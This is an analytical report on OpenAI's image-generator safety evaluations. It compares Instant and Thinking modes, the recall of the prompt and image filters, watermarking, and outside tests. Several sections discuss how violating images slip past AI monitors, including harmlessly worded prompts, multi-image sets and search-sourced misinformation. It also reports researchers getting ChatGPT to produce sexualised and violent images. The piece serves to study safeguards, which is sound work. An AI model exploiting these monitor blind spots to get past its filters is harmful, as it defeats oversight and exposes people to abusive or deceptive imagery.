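The reasoning model probably removes the harmful part of a request when it writes the instructions for GPT Image 2. If it fails, the monitor can still block the picture. OpenAI doesn't say how often safe completion alters a harmless request by mistake, or whether ChatGPT tells the user about the change.

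### The results

OpenAI used 3,112 prompts covering all the kinds of forbidden content it tracks, including violence and sexual content. An AI grader checked each picture ten times for rule violations, and OpenAI used the consensus as the result. OpenAI then worked out which violating pictures its filters would have caught, either from the prompt or from the picture.

| | Instant mode | Thinking mode |
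|---|---|---|
| Images generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Violating images | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Violating images caught by the prompt filter | 529 (77.2%) | 222 (47.8%) |
| Violating images caught by the image filter | 598 (87.3%) | 357 (76.9%) |
| Violating images caught by at least one filter | 658 (96.1%) | 406 (87.5%) |
| Violating images missed by both filters | 27 (3.9%) | 58 (12.5%) |
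| Missed images as a share of all images | 0.87% | 0.84% |

The combined catch rate, or recall, looks much worse in Thinking mode, but it covers only the violating images. The share of all images that get through also depends on how many violating images each mode makes:

Instant: 22.0% × 3.94% ≈ 0.87%

Thinking: 6.68% × 12.5% ≈ 0.84%

Thinking mode made violating images about a third as often as Instant mode, but the filters missed its violating images about three times as often, so the rates of violating images that got past the filters were nearly the same. The difference is too small to favour either mode. Even if all the images were independent, the 95% confidence intervals would overlap, at about 0.6% to 1.3% for Instant and 0.6% to 1.1% for Thinking.

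OpenAI argues that the 22.0% figure doesn't indicate a weakness in Instant mode's overall safety, because the filters stop nearly all of those images. That is true of the final result in this test, but Instant mode depends more on the filters. If someone bypassed both, 22.0% of these prompts would produce a violating picture in Instant mode, compared with 6.7% in Thinking mode.

### Why the remaining images may be harder to catch

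For every 10,000 images in the test, Instant mode made about 2,200 violating images and Thinking mode made about 670. The filters missed almost the same number in each mode, 87 in Instant and 84 in Thinking. Nearly all of the reduction was therefore in images that the filters would have caught anyway.

One hypothesis is that the reasoning model and the filters catch the same obvious cases, such as a prompt that openly asks for a gory murder scene. Once safe completion has dealt with these prompts, a larger share of the remaining violating images comes from requests that look innocent. The filters then have a lower catch rate even though they work as well as before.

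The results fit this hypothesis. The prompt filter's catch rate was 29 percentage points lower in Thinking mode, while the image filter's was only 10 points lower. That could happen if the remaining prompts were harmlessly worded but the pictures still showed forbidden content.

The lower recall could have other explanations. The reasoning model might reword a harmful request in milder terms without making the picture harmless, which would mislead the prompt filter if it reads the new wording. Thinking mode's pictures might also be more detailed, with the violation in a small part of the scene. OpenAI could test whether the mix of prompts explains the lower recall by looking only at prompts that produced violating images in both modes. If the filters caught equal shares of those images in each mode, the mix of prompts would probably be the cause.

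### Limits of the test

The prompts were deliberately difficult, so the results don't measure how often ordinary users see a violating image. But even a low rate can matter at ChatGPT's scale. In November 2026, OpenAI said people were making 4 billion images a week with ChatGPT, Codex and the API. If one in 10,000 of those came from a prompt like the ones in the test, that would be 400,000 images, and a miss rate of 1% would let 4,000 through.

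The Thinking images also aren't independent. The first run of 3,112 prompts produced so few violating images that OpenAI ran the same prompts again to measure recall more accurately. A prompt that gets past the safeguards once is more likely to do so again, so the 58 missed images could come from far fewer than 58 prompts. Some prompts must also have contributed more images than others, because the total of 6,944 isn't a multiple of 3,112.

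Both the grader and the monitor were AI models. If they overlook the same kind of violation, the test counts the picture as safe and the true miss rate is higher than reported. Using ten judgements reduces random errors, but not mistakes the grader makes every time. OpenAI doesn't report a comparison with human graders or explain whether "consensus" means a majority or all ten judgements.

The test also doesn't measure false alarms. A filter that blocked every picture would have perfect recall but make the product useless. OpenAI doesn't report how many harmless requests each mode refuses, so the results don't show which mode is better for legitimate requests on sensitive subjects, such as a history teacher's request for a picture of a battlefield.

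### Searched content and image sets

OpenAI gives no separate results for pictures based on web searches or for sets of images.

A search can bring in harmful material that wasn't in the prompt. Suppose a user asks for a poster about the latest news on Larkhaven's mayor, and the search finds an invented story about an arrest. The request is harmless, but the poster would spread a false accusation. The monitor should receive any text that goes to the image generator, but it may be unable to detect that the story is false.

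A set of images can be a problem even if each image is acceptable on its own. For example, one image might show a mayor meeting a builder, the next an envelope on a table, and the last the mayor in a new car, which together suggest a bribe. OpenAI says the monitor checks the final output image, but doesn't say whether it also checks the set as a whole.

A set also gives the filters more chances to miss a violation. If each of eight images had a 0.84% chance of being a missed violation, independently of the others, about 6.5% of sets from such prompts would contain at least one. The images share a plan, though, so the chances may not be independent and the real figure could be quite different.

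### Biological risks

An image generator could help someone make a dangerous substance by turning technical information into clear diagrams. OpenAI tested this by asking Images 2.0 for pictures, such as infographics, that might help a novice. A bioweapons expert judged that a limited number of the pictures were accurate enough to be potentially useful.

OpenAI therefore applied the safeguards it uses for models with "high" biological capability under its Preparedness Framework, the company's system for tracking severe risks. It adapted its biological safety rules for images and had the monitor apply them to all of the generator's inputs and outputs. Automated systems and human reviewers also look for patterns of misuse, and OpenAI suspends some of the accounts involved.

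OpenAI tested the monitor on 772 images in this risk category. It reports that recall and precision (the share of blocked images that break the rules) were comparable to those of its text safeguards, but gives no figures. OpenAI must have used some harmless images too, because if every image were harmful, every block would be correct and the test couldn't measure precision.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes a different test for the next version. OpenAI adapted the biology and cybersecurity tests it uses for language models. It told the image model to draw its reasoning and final answer as a picture, then graded only the answer. Neither version of the model reached the "high" threshold in biology or cybersecurity, but OpenAI kept the stricter biological safeguards as a precaution.

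This test measures the image model's own knowledge. In Thinking mode, a reasoning model with web search could supply facts that the image model lacks, so the result doesn't rule out a higher risk in that mode.

### Realistic fakes and marks of origin

OpenAI warned in April that, without safeguards, the greater realism of Images 2.0 could allow more convincing fakes of real people, places and events, such as political or sexual images. It uses filters to block such images and two kinds of marks to help people identify AI images that reach the public.

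C2PA metadata is stored in the image file and records where the picture came from. It follows an industry standard, so other companies' software can read it. But it is easy to lose. A screenshot, for example, is a new file without the original's metadata.

An invisible watermark is a pattern that software can detect but people can't see. It can survive a screenshot because it is part of the image. In April, OpenAI used its own watermark and had internal tools to check whether an image came from its products. For Images 2.5, OpenAI added SynthID, a watermark from Google DeepMind, to images from ChatGPT, Codex and the API.

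Neither mark shows whether a picture is misleading, since a festival poster and a fake photo of an arrest can carry the same watermark. The marks also help only if people check them with suitable software, and asking a chatbot may not be enough. Ahmed (2026), in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*, reports that most of the chatbots his team tested couldn't identify AI-generated images, audio or video, even when the chatbots had made the material themselves.

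### The September system card

OpenAI didn't test Thinking mode separately for Images 2.5. In September, it compared the new models, Sunburst and Flare, with Images 2.0 on one set of harmful prompts. With Images 2.0, 75.2% of the prompts led to a harmless picture. The April figures were 78.0% for Instant mode and 93.3% for Thinking mode, so the September test probably used Images 2.0 without Thinking.

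The omission may reflect a general policy. In an August document about GPT-5.6, OpenAI said it runs safety tests at the lowest reasoning settings, such as Instant, because most people use those. The document is about text models, so the policy may not apply to images.

OpenAI made several changes to the safeguards in September. Language models now help check requests before generation, and the system examines uploaded pictures together with the prompt to detect harmful edits. Unlike the April card, the September results are broken down by subject. The table shows the share of prompts for which a violating picture got past the filters.

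| Subject of the prompts | Images 2.0 | Sunburst | Flare |
|---|---|---|---|
| All subjects | 1.64% | 1.09% | 1.41% |
| Sexual content | 2.07% | 0.52% | 1.04% |
| Politics | 1.06% | 0.35% | 0.71% |
| Extremism | 2.56% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Violent and nonviolent wrongdoing | 2.45% | 2.86% | 3.27% |

None of these differences between the new models and Images 2.0 is statistically significant, and some may come from very few pictures. For example, the extremism results would fit a test of only 39 prompts in which Images 2.0 let one picture through and the new models let none through.

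Overall, the new models made harmless pictures significantly more often, at 77.0% for Sunburst and 79.4% for Flare. OpenAI didn't adjust its significance tests for the large number of comparisons, so one or two of the results for individual subjects could be due to chance.

The 1.64% rate for Images 2.0 is almost twice the 0.87% that OpenAI measured for Instant mode in April. This doesn't mean the product became less safe, because OpenAI doesn't say that it used the same prompts, and it had changed its filters in the meantime.

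The protection also worked very differently by subject. With Images 2.0, the filters stopped 87.6% of the sexual prompts, and only 10.4% led to a harmless picture. By contrast, 89.4% of the political prompts led to a picture that OpenAI counted as harmless. Safe completion could therefore make the biggest difference for sexual prompts, but OpenAI hasn't published Thinking mode's results by subject.

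A system card for Images 2.6 is listed on OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page and covers safety tests, safeguards and marks of origin.

### Independent tests of misleading images

People outside OpenAI have found it easier to make misleading pictures than one might expect from the company's figures. In an article recorded by the AI Incident Database, a writer described using Images 2.0 about a week after its release to make realistic fakes, including pictures of Elon Musk being led away by the FBI and world leaders having medical emergencies. The writer didn't share the pictures, and the article doesn't show how many attempts ChatGPT refused.

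The BBC reported that the security company Mindgard had got ChatGPT to make sexualised and violent images (carried by Capital FM as *ChatGPT can be made to generate sexualised and violent images, researchers find*). After the BBC contacted OpenAI, the company said in June that it had taken action.

For the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, Ahmed and Doyle (2026) repeated an earlier test of six image generators before the US midterm elections in November. Their paper, *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever*, reports real safety improvements at only one company.

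NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims in the news, tested OpenAI's new image generator. Its *Le nouveau générateur d’images d’OpenAI produit des images relayant des infox* (28 October 2026) reported that the generator made pictures spreading false claims about midterm candidates in 80% of cases. The date suggests that NewsGuard used Images 2.5.

This seems to conflict with OpenAI's September results, in which at most about 1% of political prompts led to a violating picture that got past the filters. The two tests probably used different prompts and may have counted different things. NewsGuard counted pictures that spread a false claim, while OpenAI counted pictures that broke its own rules. If those rules allow some pictures that NewsGuard considers misleading, OpenAI would have included them in the roughly 90% it counted as harmless. OpenAI's low figure therefore doesn't show that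 the generator rarely makes political misinformation.

According to *Election information and safeguards in 2026*, OpenAI responds to misleading deepfakes by using several kinds of marks to help people verify whether AI made or changed a picture. These marks can help after a picture has spread, but they don't prevent anyone from making it.

On 4 December, a month after Images 2.6 came out, NewsGuard's *Le nouveau générateur d’images de ChatGPT produit volontiers de fausses unes* (2026) reported that ChatGPT readily made fake front pages of real newspapers with false claims about European leaders. Thinking mode could make such pages more convincing if its search found a newspaper's current design and the day's real stories to print beside the false one. Fake front pages are also hard to filter because they may contain nothing violent or sexual, and detecting them would require checking whether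 the newspaper had printed the headline.
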